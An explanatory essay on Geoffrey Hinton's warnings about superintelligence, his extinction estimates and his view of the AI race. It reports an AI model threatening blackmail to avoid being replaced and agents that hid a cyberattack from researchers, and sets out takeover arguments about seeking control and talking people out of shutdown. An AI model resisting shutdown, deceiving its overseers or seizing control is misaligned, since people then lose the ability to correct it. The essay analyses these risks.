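# Geoffrey Hinton on racing to build superintelligence before alignment is solved

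## Why Hinton left Google and began to warn about superintelligence (2023)

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. A neural network consists of many simple, connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights. In a June 2024 conversation with Galanos for an oral history of AI at Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that when he arrived there as a graduate student in 1972, almost everyone told him neural networks were a waste of time. In the 1980s he helped to introduce backpropagation, a procedure that works out how to change each weight to reduce the network's errors. In 2012 he and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks.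 Google bought the company the three had founded, and Hinton worked half-time at Google from 2013 to 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Since 2023 he has spent much of his time warning about where this work leads. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, and says nobody knows how to keep it under control. He usually calls the danger an "existential threat", meaning that AI takes control from people and may wipe them out. The underlying research problem is alignment, or making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and what is good for them. Hinton thinks alignment is unsolved and expects companies and countries to keep developing AI anyway.

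### The departure

The New York Times reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton, then 75, had resigned from Google. He told the paper that it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports more cautiously that he partly regretted it.

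The same day, Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", not to criticise the company. WHDH, a Boston television station, carried this statement and his next sentence, which praised Google for acting very responsibly. According to The Decoder (2023), he qualified that praise within days, telling The Guardian that Google had behaved as responsibly as a company can under capitalism, but that it ultimately answers to its shareholders.

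Hinton's age was also a reason he left. Brown listed it alongside his change of mind in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that May, and a year later Hinton told Galanos that he had left "because I was old" and had used the occasion to give a warning. The familiar story that he resigned in order to speak therefore slightly oversimplifies why he retired, though he did use his freedom to speak. He also told Galanos that he concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers of AI, while many of them dismissed this one as science fiction.

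In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, but Hinton had not, because he doubted that anyone would stop. On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. This was consistent with his earlier decision, because the statement did not call for a halt.

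### Copies that pool what they learn

A failed attempt to reduce the electricity AI uses changed Hinton's mind. *Rage Against the Machine*, a late-2023 profile in Toronto Life, describes his work on the problem at Google. By one estimate, ChatGPT used a gigawatt-hour a day, while a human brain runs on about 12 watts. Hinton tried to build networks that worked more like the brain, but although they used less power, they also performed worse. For half a century he had assumed that making networks more brain-like would make them cleverer. He now began to suspect that digital networks had an advantage the brain could never have.

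In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) uses "digital intelligence" to mean a neural network whose weights an engineer can copy exactly, so that the same model runs on physically different machines. This requires digital computers, which use a great deal of energy and must be manufactured very precisely. A network on low-power analogue hardware, like a brain, uses less energy by exploiting the quirks of its own particular parts. What it has learned is therefore useless to any other piece of hardware and is lost when its own hardware fails.

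Exact copying makes a special kind of learning possible. Take 10,000 copies of one network, all with the same weights, and give each copy different material to read. Each copy works out how it would change its own weights to absorb what it has read; call these changes Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on up to Δₙ, where n is 10,000. The copies then exchange their proposed changes, and every one of them makes the same update:

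new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

All 10,000 copies are now identical again, and each has learned something from material that only one of them read. Then the cycle repeats. In a podcast clip in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says the copies "change all their weights by the average of what everybody wants". This works only because each connection plays the same part in every copy, so a change that helps one can also help the others. The connections in two human brains don't correspond in this way, so people have to use language to share what they learn.

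Hinton has put numbers on how much more information copies of a neural network can share than people can. If a network has a trillion connections, he said on the same podcast, its copies exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share. In a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Ontario, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he said a sentence carries roughly 100 bits. A trillion bits is therefore equivalent to about ten billion sentences. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need nearly 1,600 years to say that many.

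Hinton's multiples vary. According to the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which he gave in June 2025, digital systems share knowledge millions of times more efficiently than people. In Hobart in early January 2026, according to another summary, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he compared a billion bits with 100, a factor of ten million. At Queen's later that month, the factor was in the billions. These figures should be read as illustrations rather than measurements. A bit of weight change is also not the same as a bit of knowledge, because much of what one copy learns will duplicate what the others have learned, and a listener who already knows a subject can learn a lot from one sentence. But even if these differences reduced an advantage of ten billion by a factor of a thousand, it would still be ten million.

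Hinton also made a weaker comparison, in a 60 Minutes exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship. He noted that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knew far more. He took this to suggest that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. They may, but they also train on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so the comparison cannot show that they learn more from each page. The copying argument explains their greater knowledge without assuming this.

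A system that only pooled what people have written might know everything without surpassing anyone at reasoning, so it would not be superintelligent. Asked about this in Hobart, Hinton pointed to the history of Go programs. The early ones imitated expert moves and could not surpass the experts. Later ones played against themselves, found new strategies and became unbeatable. He expects language models to improve in a similar way by reasoning about their own beliefs, finding contradictions and learning from them, and he thinks this has begun. This part of his case is a forecast, while his point about sharing weights describes how engineers already train networks. Together they sharply shortened his timetable. He had once thought that superintelligence might take up to a century, according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), a report of a public lecture he gave there. By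 2023 he was telling Toronto Life that machines might overtake people in five to 20 years.

### Whether language models understand

Many people who heard the warning did not believe a chatbot could become dangerous. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, and a common view is that it produces likely strings of words without understanding them. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues gave this view its slogan in 2021 when they called such models "stochastic parrots". Hinton calls the idea crazy in *Living with Alien Beings*, the abstract of a talk at MIT.

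His reason is how the models work. A model turns each word into a long list of numbers that represent features of its meaning, then adjusts the lists based on the surrounding words until they fit together. It does not store sentences. In 1985 Hinton built a tiny network that worked this way, as a theory of how people get meaning from words. In Hobart he gave the example "She scrummed him with the frying pan." People can tell roughly what she did even though they have never seen the verb before, because the other words limit what it can mean. Hinton thinks that understanding a sentence, for a person or a machine, consists only of finding features that fit together.

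Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the last century, argued in The New York Times in 2023 that language models understand nothing. According to Hinton, one of Chomsky's reasons is that they cannot explain why certain constructions occur in no human language. Hinton replies that this is like saying someone doesn't understand cars unless they can explain why no car has five wheels, when understanding a car means knowing why pressing the accelerator makes it go faster. Hinton calls Chomsky a cult leader, so his account of Chomsky's argument should be treated with some caution. But the two men do seem to disagree about what counts as understanding, since Chomsky wants a theory of what a language can and cannot be, while Hinton is satisfied by competent use. Shalev Lifshitz, an undergraduate, argued the point with Hinton in front of a Toronto audience in October 2023. He told the Schwartz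 Reisman Institute, in *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, that he was still on the fence and that the answer depended on the definition of "understanding".

Hinton's warning does not depend on how that definition is settled. A chess program can beat its opponent whether or not it understands chess, and a system that plans and persuades better than people do would be a problem under either definition.

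### Subgoals and control

Hinton argues that subgoals, rather than intelligence alone, could give an AI a reason to push people aside. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts because it helps achieve the goal it was given. For example, an assistant that has to get someone to a conference adopts the aim of booking a flight. Developers want systems to do this unprompted because nobody wants to dictate every step. In Toronto Life, Hinton compares this to a general who says "Kill the other side" and leaves the soldiers to work out where to point their guns.

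Some subgoals help with almost any goal, so an AI could pursue them without malice or even a badly chosen goal. A system has to stay switched on to achieve anything, and it can do more with more money, computing power or authority, so survival and control are both useful. According to Brown, Hinton told his audience in May 2023 that an AI would "very quickly realize that getting more control is a very good subgoal".

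In a September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, Hinton gave the example of asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he said that a moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that killing them was probably not the idea. Hinton grants that greater intelligence would cure the excessive literalness that the example is often used to illustrate. But he worries that present systems are mainly concerned with whatever goal someone gives them, not with human well-being. Even a very benevolent superintelligence, he added, would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

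Hinton thinks that a superintelligence would talk people out of turning it off. He asks his listeners to imagine a world in which two-year-olds hold power and an adult could take it by promising them free candy. His Toronto colleague David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety, described to Toronto Life a slower way for people to lose control, which involves no trickery. In his account, companies and governments that hand decisions to machines outcompete those that do not, and people gradually lose their place in everything that matters.

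The best objection to this comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun argues that intelligence does not imply a drive to dominate. People have that drive because they descend from social animals that competed for rank, and machines have no such ancestry. Their builders choose their goals, and can choose goals that make them obedient. Hinton told Galanos that LeCun thinks that, "since we built them", we will be able to make them do what we want.

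Hinton's main reply is that the subgoal argument never relied on a drive to dominate. A system can work out that control would help it achieve other goals without wanting control for its own sake. He adds that builders will supply some of the missing instinct themselves, since a robot that moves about in the world has to avoid damage. He also has evidence that he lacked in 2023. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that he answered LeCun by pointing to models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. In the case he described in Hobart, researchers let a model read invented emails, from which it learned that it was to be replaced and that an engineer was having an affair. The model came up with the threat by itself, though the researchers had staged the scene and planted the material for blackmail. The incident he cited to The Atlantic was not staged.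 In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and by Hinton's account they worked together and hid what they were doing from the researchers. Both cases show deception in the service of an ordinary goal, which is the pattern he predicts, and not a desire to rule.

Another of Hinton's answers accepts more of LeCun's premise. In the Oxford lecture of February 2024, he agreed that digital intelligence has not evolved and said that this ought to make it less prone to religion and war. But he argued that competition could start evolution. If several superintelligences compete for computing hardware, the one that grabs the most becomes the most capable, and any system with even a slight concern for its own survival will tend to beat those with none. After enough rounds, the survivors would behave much like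 chimpanzees, however benevolent their designers had meant them to be.

This argument is weaker than the one about subgoals, at least for now. Selection needs variety, and copies that keep averaging their weights stay identical, so the competition would have to be between different models. At present, companies and their customers decide which models get more hardware, and they mostly reward usefulness. The argument would be stronger if AI systems began to acquire hardware for themselves, and Hinton told Toronto Life in 2023 that some companies already let AI obtain server space without human approval.

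LeCun is right that intelligence alone does not produce a desire to rule, and Hinton can concede this without giving up much of his argument. They disagree about whether engineers can build a system that chooses its own subgoals and still reliably does what less intelligent beings want. LeCun expects that they can. Hinton told Galanos that he thought it "improbable, but maybe possible", and that it was the most urgent problem in AI. He had been blunter with the Toronto audience in October 2023, saying that his best guess was that the machines would take over and that he hoped he was wrong.

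## His estimates of extinction risk and his Nobel statements (2024)

Hinton's best guess in 2023 was that AI would take over, but newspapers usually cite a much lower estimate from him, a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. He reached the lower estimate by taking into account the views of people who disagree with him. News reports have added to the confusion by treating forecasts of three different events as forecasts of the same event.

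AI might become more intelligent than people by some date. It might then take control from them. Having taken control, it might kill everyone. A person's stated probability that AI will wipe out humanity is their extinction estimate, often called p(doom). For any given period, the three events are related like this:

chance of extinction = chance that AI surpasses people × chance that it then takes control × chance that it then kills everyone

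A 20% chance of takeover is therefore a less gloomy forecast than a 20% chance of extinction, because people might survive under the control of machines. The formula leaves out misuse, such as someone using AI to design a virus that could kill a great many people without any machine taking over.

### The figures in order

Hinton's earlier estimate of the risk was 10%, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In 2024 he said he thought it was "more than 50 percent", as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such remarks from If Anyone Builds It. The collection omits what he said next, which was that he doesn't usually give the higher figure because other people think the risk is smaller, and that a plausible number that takes into account "the opinions of everybody I know" is 10 to 20%. He was speaking of the existential threat, which in his usage covers takeover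 as well as extinction, so even the higher figure may not be an extinction estimate.

In December 2024 an interviewer on BBC Radio 4's Today programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about a possible AI apocalypse. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he said. When the interviewer asked whether the odds had risen, he replied, "If anything." NDTV reported this as a chance of extinction over the next three decades, and other writers have attributed the thirty years to Hinton, including Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (October 2025). But NDTV's quotations from him contain no time span. The thirty years may have come from the interviewer or a journalist, and attributing them to Hinton would require better evidence.

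In 2025, Hinton gave the same figure for an AI takeover rather than for extinction. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that he told CBS in April there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". He called it a "wild guess" and said that nearly all experts could agree only that the probability was above 1% and below 99%. In the same interview, he compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up.

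That July, the journalist Nicholas Thompson put it to Hinton that he had estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Hinton answered, "More or less, yes," and added that such numbers "are all just gut feelings". They then agreed that this meant a 20% chance of human extinction, not the certain loss of a fifth of humanity. Thompson, however, had supplied both the number and the period. keenon's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'* summarises another interview, in which Hinton said that 10 to 20% "means nobody's got a clue what's going to happen".

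In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. When the BBC asked Hinton about this, he said 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that he thought it would be silly to say 1%. He also said that he once thought in terms of 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer.

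It isn't clear what those periods measure. The Chinese account treats them as the time until a catastrophe, but they closely resemble his forecasts of when AI will surpass people. He was already giving five to 20 years for that in 2023, and in April 2025 he told CBS that AI with human-level abilities could arrive in ten years or less. If he meant the time until a catastrophe, his tone has changed more than the yearly risk he implied, since 20% over 20 years and 10% over ten, spread evenly, both come to about 1% a year. In November 2026, when Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, he gave no number but said there was "a significant chance of that".

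### How much of the number is his

Hinton has never published a method for combining his own view with other people's. A simple weighted average shows how it could work. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that his own view is 55%, that his peers' is 5%, and that he gives his own view a weight of w:

public figure = w × 55% + (1 − w) × 5%

A weight of 0.1 on one's own estimate gives 10%, 0.2 gives 15% and 0.3 gives 20%. Someone who privately thinks disaster is more likely than not can therefore reach Hinton's public range by giving most of the weight to the estimates of less worried people.

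Nobody can work out what he believes from the public figure, because many combinations of opinions and weights would produce the same number. The result also depends on the rule for combining them. If he gave both sides equal weight, a plain average would be 30%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which forecasters sometimes use instead, would give about 20%.

The averaging may also explain why the figure has barely moved since 2024. If Hinton raised his own estimate from 55% to 75%, and the weight he gave it stayed at 0.2, the public figure would rise only from 15% to 19%, which is still within "10 to 20". Anyone who averages Hinton's number with those of the sceptics counts the sceptics twice, since his number already allows for their views.

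Hinton has some reason to defer like this, since other researchers know things he doesn't, and a scientist who is alone in expecting disaster ought to wonder why. But his peers' opinions are good evidence only if they have examined the arguments for themselves, and an average doesn't show whether they have. He would be more informative if he always gave both figures, as he did in 2024.

### What he said in Stockholm

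Hinton advises young scientists with an unpopular idea to keep it until they have worked out why it is wrong, and to ignore what others say. He gave this advice in an interview recorded in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, four days before he received his Nobel Prize, which the Nobel Prize website published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He described himself as "very good at ignoring what other people say." His atheist parents had sent him to a Christian school at seven, he said, where everybody else believed something that seemed to him obvious nonsense. He thought this had prepared him for the decades when most of his field dismissed neural networks.

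He plainly doesn't ignore them when he estimates the risk of extinction, but the two attitudes can be reconciled. He told the interviewer that most unpopular ideas are wrong and that only occasionally one turns out to be right. It makes sense for some researchers to pursue such ideas stubbornly, since a rare success can make up for many failures, but that doesn't justify telling the public that a minority view is probably true.

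Most of what Hinton said about timing concerned when AI would surpass people. He guessed that there was a 50% chance of this happening in five to 20 years, then remembered that he had been saying so for a year and revised the range: "I guess my guess now is between four and 19 years." He changed the forecast only to account for the year that had passed, which suggests that nothing in 2024 had made him much more or less confident. He said it might take much longer, but thought it "quite likely" to happen within 20 years.

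Hinton said that anyone who thought it was all going to be fine was crazy, and so was anyone who thought AI would inevitably take over. He was rejecting certainty in both directions, which is compatible with an estimate of more than 50%.

Combined with the forecast he accepted from Thompson seven months later, this forecast implies a higher risk once AI surpasses people. If AI has an even chance of surpassing people within 20 years, and a 20% chance of killing everyone in the same period, then the chance that it kills everyone once it has surpassed them is 20 divided by 50, or 40%. Reading "quite likely" as 80% lowers this to 25%. Hinton has not done this calculation in public, and gut feelings may be too imprecise for it. Still, his headline figure is lower partly because superintelligence might take more than 20 years to arrive.

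Another part is the hope that somebody will learn how to control AI. In February 2026 he told a Canadian Senate committee that if nobody finds a solution before AI becomes more intelligent than people, "I think we're toast" (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). That is close to certainty, but only if nobody finds a solution in time. An overall figure of 10 to 20% therefore makes sense only if he gives researchers a fair chance of success, or expects superintelligence to arrive after the period his estimate covers. The estimate should also change with how much work people do on the problem.

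Asked in the Stockholm interview what he would have done differently, Hinton said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner. He had always assumed that superintelligence was a long way off, although the computer science pioneer Alan Turing had implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became cleverer than they were. This regret is narrower than the one newspapers reported in 2023, that he regretted his life's work. In the interview that keenon summarises, he said that without his contribution the AI revolution would have been delayed by perhaps a week.

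Hinton gave his banquet speech on Tuesday 10 December (Hemmadi, 2024, *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech*). BetaKit published the full text, which is three paragraphs long, in *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*. Hinton first said that AI would raise productivity in almost every industry and would be a wonderful advance if everyone shared equally in the gains. He then listed dangers that were already present or close, including mass surveillance, phishing, new viruses, and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill.

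He ended with the existential threat. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said. He added that there was now evidence that if companies "motivated by short-term profits" created these new beings, "our safety will not be the top priority". He called for urgent research on how to prevent them from wanting to take control.

Hinton's Nobel banquet speech gave no probability of extinction. Its claim about companies is easier to check than any extinction estimate, because outsiders can look at what companies spend on safety and what they lobby for. Hinton did not say at the banquet which evidence he had in mind, though. He evidently still liked the speech 14 months later, when he read most of it to Canadian senators and called it his "canned opening statement". He added one sentence, telling them not to accept lobbyists' claims that any regulation would stifle innovation.

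### Huang's objection and the radiologists

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, rejected Hinton's numbers. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Huang told a New York Times podcast in September 2026 that the 10 to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". Huang also said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong."

Huang sells AI hardware, so he has an interest in the answer, but the first part of his criticism is fair. Nobody can derive the figure from past cases, because there have been no superintelligences. Hinton largely agrees, having called it a wild guess and a gut feeling. But a lack of science doesn't make the risk small. Someone who is confident that it is negligible also needs evidence, and has no better record to draw on.

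The second part is an exaggeration. Hinton correctly predicted for decades that neural networks would work, when most of his colleagues thought they wouldn't. He told The Guardian in October 2026 that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other, and that "it's all happened."

Huang does have one very good example. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within about five years. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. Hinton told Thompson in 2025 that he had been talking only about interpreting scans, and had expected AI to read most of them within five years while radiologists checked the results. He thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession was. When Thompson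 started calculating that this meant 2031, Hinton said it would be foolish to be exact after getting it so wrong once.

He is a little generous to himself in this clarification, since advice to stop training radiologists is about jobs as well as scans. By February 2026 he had a better explanation. When a senator who was also a physician reminded him of the forecast, he replied that health care is an elastic market, meaning that people will use more of it as more becomes available. Radiologists now work with AI, and together they interpret many more images. The slowness of hospitals explains why AI took longer than he expected to read scans, but radiologists can keep their jobs even where AI reads them because demand is elastic.

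This failure casts doubt on Hinton's sense of timing, particularly where a forecast depends on how institutions behave. He predicted AI's effects on one profession too early, but he has also underestimated what AI could do. He told the same senators that ten years earlier nobody, "not even the strongest enthusiasts like me", would have predicted today's language models. A forecast of takeover depends on both AI's abilities and its effects, so his record is a reason to treat his dates as very uncertain rather than to shift them all earlier or all later.

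He also told the senators that looking into the future during rapid progress is like looking into fog, and that nobody has any idea what will happen in ten years. That is consistent with the 10% estimate he endorsed that September for the coming decade only if he uses the number as Axios suggests people inside AI laboratories do, as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented.

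### Whether the exact number matters

In the interview that Constantin reports, Hinton answered Huang that he had been warning of a grave danger, not making a specific forecast. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. This argument about how to act under uncertainty doesn't need an accurate number, because a sensible passenger would also refuse at 5% or 1%. The comparison is imperfect, because a passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, whereas delaying AI would also delay its benefits. But if the crash would kill everyone, the benefits would have to be very large to justify even a small chance of it.

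The argument fails if the risk is small enough, and LeCun thinks it is. He has put it below 0.01%, and below the chance of an asteroid wiping people out. That is at least a thousand times lower than Hinton's public figure, so averaging the two would not produce a real compromise. They differ because they disagree about whether engineers can build machines that reliably do what people want.

Other researchers mostly fall between them. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, the largest survey of its kind. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is only one way of reaching the first, so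 it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that a question's wording can double these estimates, which is also the difference between Hinton's 10% and his 20%.

The survey is also three years old and predates the AI agents that have alarmed Hinton most. More recent figures come from much smaller or less representative groups. Three of the five experts whom Snoswell and colleagues consulted in 2025 said that AI poses no existential risk. Axios lists higher estimates from Elon Musk (up to 20%) and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (25%), though Amodei was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Hinton's public figure is not unusual among these estimates. His private one, above 50%, is far higher than the survey's median, but the bus argument does not depend on it, because a 5% risk would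 be enough to keep most people off the bus.

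## Why he doubts that AI can be stopped, and why he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (2023 to early 2026)

Hinton has said since 2023 that nobody will stop the development of AI. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and four months later he told Canadian senators that he didn't believe in slowing AI down. Whether he contradicted himself depends on why he thinks stopping is unlikely and whether his reasons apply to superintelligence or only to AI in general.

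### The pause he would not back

In the first week of May 2023, Hinton gave several answers about stopping AI development that are hard to reconcile. He told The New York Times that companies shouldn't "scale this up more until they have understood whether they can control it". Brown reports that two days after that article appeared, Hinton told a conference that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it. He told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", and CNN that if the United States stopped, "China wouldn't" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). Then, on 5 May, he wrote on Twitter that people should keep developing AI because it had so much possible benefit, but should put "comparable resources" into making it safe.

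Perhaps he wanted companies to go on improving the systems they had without building much larger ones. He didn't draw that line himself, though.

Early in 2024, someone at a Toronto event asked him whether AI was moving too fast. He agreed that it was, but said he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter the year before because slowing AI down "is not feasible" and "is not the main point", according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. He thought the main point was to work out how to make AI benevolent.

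Infeasibility is the better of these two reasons. Hinton believes that people are in deep trouble if superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to control it, so he should greatly value the extra time a pause would give researchers to work on the problem, even though it would not solve it.

### What keeps the race going

His first example was competition between companies. He told The New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of its technology until Microsoft threatened Google's main business by adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and that Google then hurried to release a chatbot of its own. He thought any company under capitalism would do the same.

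His favourite evidence is the OpenAI board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days. At the Toronto event Hinton called this a situation "slanted entirely in favor of safety" in which profits still won. But the non-profit board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it, and it never said he was moving too fast. A later example supports Hinton's point more directly. On 26 February 2026 Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, told the senators who had just heard Hinton that Anthropic had gone back on a safety pledge the day before because of competition.

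Shareholders would press for speed even if a company had no rivals. On a 2026 podcast quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton said that companies have a legal duty to try to maximise profits and none to "not wipe out human beings". He overstates the law. American directors have wide discretion over how they serve shareholders, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. But the pressure doesn't depend on a legal duty. Hinton said in the same interview that Anthropic has to raise money to keep up, and that investors who dislike its caution can invest elsewhere.

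Countries also compete, and Hinton thinks this weakens regulation and makes a halt less likely. He told the senators that if one country regulates AI and another doesn't, the second gains an advantage. David Duvenaud, who expects those who adopt AI to outcompete those who don't, told them that no country, industry or worker can do much to slow the process alone.

The last reason is that AI is useful, which would remain true even if all the rivalry ended. "I don't believe in slowing it down," Hinton said, according to the Senate of Canada's transcript, and he added that he didn't think it would be possible, because AI has so many good uses. He contrasted it with the hydrogen bomb, which the United States could conceivably have decided not to develop, as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wanted, because "it's only good for blowing things up". AI, he said, will be hugely valuable in health care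 and education, and will make almost every industry more efficient. In October 2026 he was still giving AI's value, and the money behind it, as reasons why it won't stop, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).

Hinton's comparison with Oppenheimer is more pessimistic than he made it sound. Oppenheimer lost the argument, and both superpowers built hydrogen bombs within a few years. Rivalry was enough to make them build a weapon with no civilian use, so AI, which also has medical uses, should be even harder to stop.

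### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Rivals can end up in a race that neither wants. Hinton hasn't set this out formally, but a small game with made-up payoffs shows how it happens. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

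If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by holding back.

This version leaves out the danger that worries Hinton. Suppose that if either side races, AI may take control from both of them, and subtract a cost x from both payoffs to represent that risk. With x = 2, the game becomes:

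| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now A does best by holding back if B holds back, since 3 is better than 2. But if B races, A still does better by racing, since −1 is better than −2. What A should do depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks there is a probability q that B will hold back, then

A's expected gain from holding back instead of racing = q × (x − 1) − (1 − q) = qx − 1

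A should therefore hold back if q is greater than 1/x. If x is 2, A has to be more than 50% confident that B will hold back, and if x is 5, more than 20% confident. If x is below 1, A should race whatever it expects B to do.

Fear of a takeover can therefore make joint restraint stable, but only if both governments take the danger seriously and each has some confidence in the other. A government that agreed with LeCun would set x close to zero and race. (The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it added enough, holding back would be best even against a rival who raced.)

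In July 2025 Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested to Hinton a worldwide AI treaty like those on nuclear arms. Hinton answered that AI is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, according to the transcript of One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He said a country would need access to its rivals' servers, and they would refuse because that country could then see everything.

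### What rival governments would share

He is more hopeful about cooperation on safety. Countries collaborate where their interests align, he told the senators, and "only pretend to collaborate" where they don't. China and the United States already use cyberattacks against each other and interfere in each other's elections, so he expects no real agreement on either. He also expects none on autonomous weapons, because the countries that sell arms want to build them. His one hope for these weapons, he told Dearlove, is that once armies have used them, people may be horrified enough to ban them, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War.

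But no government wants AI to take over. Hinton said that a country that discovered how to prevent a takeover would immediately tell all the others, because it wouldn't want AI to take over those countries either. GZERO Media (2025) reports that he made the same case on television in December 2025 and named controlling superintelligence as one of the few areas where governments might work together.

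Hinton cites the Cold War as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent a nuclear war. He dates this to the 1950s, but the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the first test-ban treaty came in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. Both countries also kept building warheads. The precedent is good evidence that enemies can cooperate to avoid a shared catastrophe, but it gives little reason to think such cooperation would stop a race.

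Sharing safety methods could even speed the race up. In the game, a method that makes takeover less likely lowers x. If x falls from 5 to 2, the confidence each side needs in the other before it holds back rises from 20% to 50%. That would be acceptable if the method worked as well as both governments believed, but if they overestimated it, everyone would be worse off.

Governments might also be slower than Hinton expects to share ways of making AI do what its owner wants, because these have many uses besides preventing a takeover. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, began partly as safety research and helped to make chatbots good enough to sell. Armies would also want a reliable method of control. Methods that let countries check on each other are the most likely to slow the race, since they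 would raise q, but Hinton has said much less about them.

### The statement he signed

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports doing so. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

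Hinton's name was near the top of the list, beside those of two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the retired admiral Mike Mullen; Prince Harry; and an adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the May 2023 statement on extinction, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

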